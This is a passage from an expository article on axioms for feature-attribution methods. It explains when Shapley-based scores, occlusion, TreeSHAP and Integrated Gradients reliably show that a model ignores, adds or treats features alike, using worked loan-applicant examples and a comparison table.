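Under this definition, the product-kernel rule isn't always minimal. Suppose the model stores two past applicants with equal incomes, one who owned a home and one who didn't, each with a weight of 1. The factor for home ownership is 1 if the new applicant matches the stored one and 0.5 if not. If the new applicant has the same income as the stored ones, the prediction is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 whether or not she owns a home. A different income shrinks both products by the same factor, so owning a home still makes no difference and the feature is unused. But removing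 the feature replaces both of its factors with 1, which raises the same-income applicant's prediction to 2 and gives home ownership a score of −0.5. Real data would seldom balance so exactly, but the example shows that an auditor can't treat a nonzero score from this method as proof that the model uses a feature.

Correlation can also make pair scores misleading, even when they are used to avoid the problems of single-feature scores. For the additive model with a correlation of 0.8 and an input of $(1, 1)$, the Shapley–Taylor index with conditional removal gives 1.8 to each feature and −1.6 to the pair, although the features don't interact in the model. The OR model also had positive single scores and a negative pair score, but its features do interact. An interaction index therefore needs a minimal removal rule to show whether two features interact in the model.

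### From a minimal decomposition to guaranteed scores

Gevaert and Saeys give sufficient conditions for Functional Null and Functional Dummy, each combining minimality with a game-level axiom. The conditions are easiest to follow when the game measures the model's output.

**Functional Null** holds if the decomposition is minimal and the rule that divides the payoff satisfies the null axiom. If a model does not depend on the postcode, it can be written without any function of the postcode, so every term that includes the postcode is zero in a minimal decomposition. The postcode then adds nothing to any coalition, and the null axiom gives it a score of zero.

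**Functional Dummy** holds if the decomposition is minimal and the rule satisfies the dummy axiom. If the model is additive in income, it can be written as a function $g$ of income plus a function of the other features. A minimal decomposition then has only one term that includes income, so income adds the same amount to every coalition, and by the dummy axiom that amount is its score. Under baseline removal, the score is $g(x_i) - g(b_i)$. Under marginal removal, the average of $g$ over the reference data replaces $g(b_i)$.

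Under baseline or marginal removal, both guarantees hold for any weighted average of a feature's marginal contributions, because every such average satisfies the dummy axiom. These averages include the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, leave-one-out and the random-order values. Efficiency and symmetry do not help an auditor find out whether the model uses the postcode.

If a game uses squared error instead of the model's output, Functional Null still holds but Functional Dummy may not. Removing an unused feature doesn't change the prediction, so it doesn't change the error. But suppose the model is $x_1 + x_2$, the baseline is zero, and the correct answer for each of two applicants is 2. The first applicant's input is $(1,1)$. Adding $x_1$ to the empty set reduces the squared error from 4 to 1, and adding it after $x_2$ reduces the error from 1 to 0, so $x_1$ gets the average reduction, 2.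 The second applicant's input is $(1,0)$. Adding $x_1$ reduces the error from 4 to 1 in both orders, so it gets 3, even though its value is the same for both applicants. The model is additive and the decomposition of its output is minimal, but squaring the error creates an interaction between the features.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Leave-one-out with conditional removal satisfies Functional Null although the decomposition isn't minimal. Its score for feature $i$ is

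$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid \text{all features except } i\big].$$

If the model ignores $i$, the other features determine the output, so the leave-one-out score is zero. In the earlier model $f = x_1$, the unused postcode had a single-feature term of $\sigma x_2$ and an interaction with income of $-\sigma x_2$. The leave-one-out score is the sum of the two, which is zero, while the Shapley value includes only half of the interaction and equals $\sigma x_2/2$. However, leave-one-out still violates Functional Dummy. For $x_1 + x_2$, it gives income a score of $x_1 - \sigma x_2$, which depends on savings.

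An auditor who insists on realistic inputs can therefore keep Functional Null, but she must give up efficiency and accept zero scores for exact copies.

### When interchangeable features get equal scores

Minimality doesn't guarantee Functional Symmetry. The rent and phone payments with unequal baseline values showed this earlier, since baseline removal is always minimal.

Symmetry depends on whether the removal rule treats the two features alike. Removing feature 2 must give the same result as swapping features 2 and 3 in the model, removing feature 3 and then swapping back. Suppose the rule meets this condition, swapping the two features never changes the model's output, and the applicant has equal values for them. Then adding either feature to a coalition that contains neither gives the same value. The features are therefore symmetric players, and any division rule that satisfies the symmetry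 axiom gives them equal scores. Functional Anonymity follows if the removal rule treats all features alike and the division rule satisfies anonymity at the level of the game.

For baseline removal, this means the two features need the same baseline value for Functional Symmetry, and all features need the same one for Functional Anonymity. For marginal removal, it isn't enough for the features to have the same individual distributions.

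Suppose three features each have a standard normal distribution. Features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, and feature 3 is independent of both. Consider the models $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$. They are the same except that features 2 and 3 have traded roles. Marginal removal gives:

| Model | $v$(none) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Score of $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
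| $x_1x_3$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Functional Anonymity would require $x_3$ to get the same score in the second model as $x_2$ gets in the first, but $x_2$ gets 0.1 and $x_3$ gets 0.5. When the method removes all the features, it draws their replacement values from the same row of data, so the average of $x_1x_2$ reflects the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The average of $x_1x_3$ is zero because $x_1$ and $x_3$ are independent.

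On the same data, the scores also violate Functional Symmetry. Features 2 and 3 are interchangeable in the sum of the two models, $x_1(x_2 + x_3)$. By linearity, the sum's scores for features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, so features 2 and 3 get different scores even though they have equal values, averages and variances.

Marginal removal satisfies Functional Symmetry if swapping the two features leaves the joint distribution of all the features unchanged. It satisfies Functional Anonymity if this holds for every pair of features. QII draws each removed feature separately, ignoring correlations, so it only requires the swapped features to have the same individual distribution.

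The condition on the joint distribution is also sufficient for conditional removal. In the example of income and savings, swapping the two features leaves the distribution unchanged, and each gets a score of 1 for an applicant with the input $(1,1)$. A method can thus satisfy Functional Symmetry while violating both Functional Null and Functional Dummy.

For path-dependent TreeSHAP, even such a distribution may not help. The scorecard gives one point each for a job and a home, and swapping the two would leave its population unchanged. Yet when the tree splits on the job first, the order of the splits is enough to give an applicant with both 0.65 for the job and 0.35 for the home.

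### Comparing methods

Here *occlusion* means replacing one feature, or one part of an image, with a fixed value and recording how much the output changes. It is leave-one-out with baseline removal. For games that measure the model's output, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Functional Null | Functional Dummy | Functional Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | yes | yes | if the two baseline values are equal |
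| Occlusion | yes | yes | if the two baseline values are equal |
| Marginal Shapley | yes | yes | if swapping the features leaves the joint distribution unchanged |
| Conditional Shapley | no | no | if swapping the features leaves the joint distribution unchanged |
| Conditional leave-one-out | yes | no | if swapping the features leaves the joint distribution unchanged |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | no | no | no |

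Each method except path-dependent TreeSHAP is also guaranteed to satisfy Functional Anonymity if the condition in the last column holds for every pair of features.

These last two axioms are more useful for some data than for others. In a bank's data, age and income have different units and distributions, so they are unlikely to satisfy the conditions. The pixels of an image, by contrast, all have the same range. With a black baseline, baseline Shapley and occlusion satisfy all four axioms exactly, but marginal Shapley may still score equal pixels differently because the centre of a typical photograph looks different from its edges.

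In an additive model, where each feature has only its own term, baseline Shapley and occlusion both give feature $i$ a score of $g(x_i) - g(b_i)$, and the user only has to choose the baseline. When features interact, the two methods can give very different scores while satisfying the same functional axioms, as in the earlier example, where $x_2$ received scores of 14 and 24.

### What the system leaves out

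Gevaert and Saeys include no functional version of efficiency or linearity, so a useless method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy Functional Null, Functional Symmetry and Functional Anonymity. Yeh and colleagues' conditions for efficiency and linearity can supply the missing guarantees. When the game measures the model's output, the scores from an efficient division rule add up to $f(x)$ minus the constant term of the decomposition.

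Integrated Gradients doesn't build a game from coalitions, so the conditions on removal rules don't apply to it, but we can still check the functional axioms directly. If a model ignores a feature, the model's slope in that direction is always zero, so the feature's score is zero too. If a feature is additive, adding up the model's slope in that direction along the line gives $g(x_i) - g(b_i)$. Functional Symmetry and Functional Anonymity also hold when the baseline values are equal. Integrated Gradients therefore satisfies all four axioms under the same conditions as baseline Shapley, although the two can divide an interaction differently, as they did for $x_1x_2^2$.

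Sarpong and Commey describe two traditions of axioms, one from Shapley's cooperative games and one from the 2017 paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan that introduced Integrated Gradients. They point out that many axioms in one have counterparts in the other. The functional axioms make some of these connections exact because they apply to scores from either tradition, but they are not grounds for preferring either tradition. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of axioms that each single out Integrated Gradients, and all four have to include conditions that baseline Shapley violates.

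The functional axioms also treat a model as a function defined on every conceivable input. As the example of two features that are always equal showed, a method that satisfies both efficiency and Functional Null has to test some models on inputs describing people who can't exist. This suits an auditor who wants to know which inputs the software reads, but the guarantee doesn't cover which feature's information the decisions reflect.

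Finally, the preprint reports no user study. Its theorems show which conclusions a careful reader could draw from a set of scores, but not whether people actually draw them. For example, a loan officer might see different income scores for two applicants with the same income. To tell whether an interaction or a correlation caused the difference, she would first need to know which removal rule the software used.
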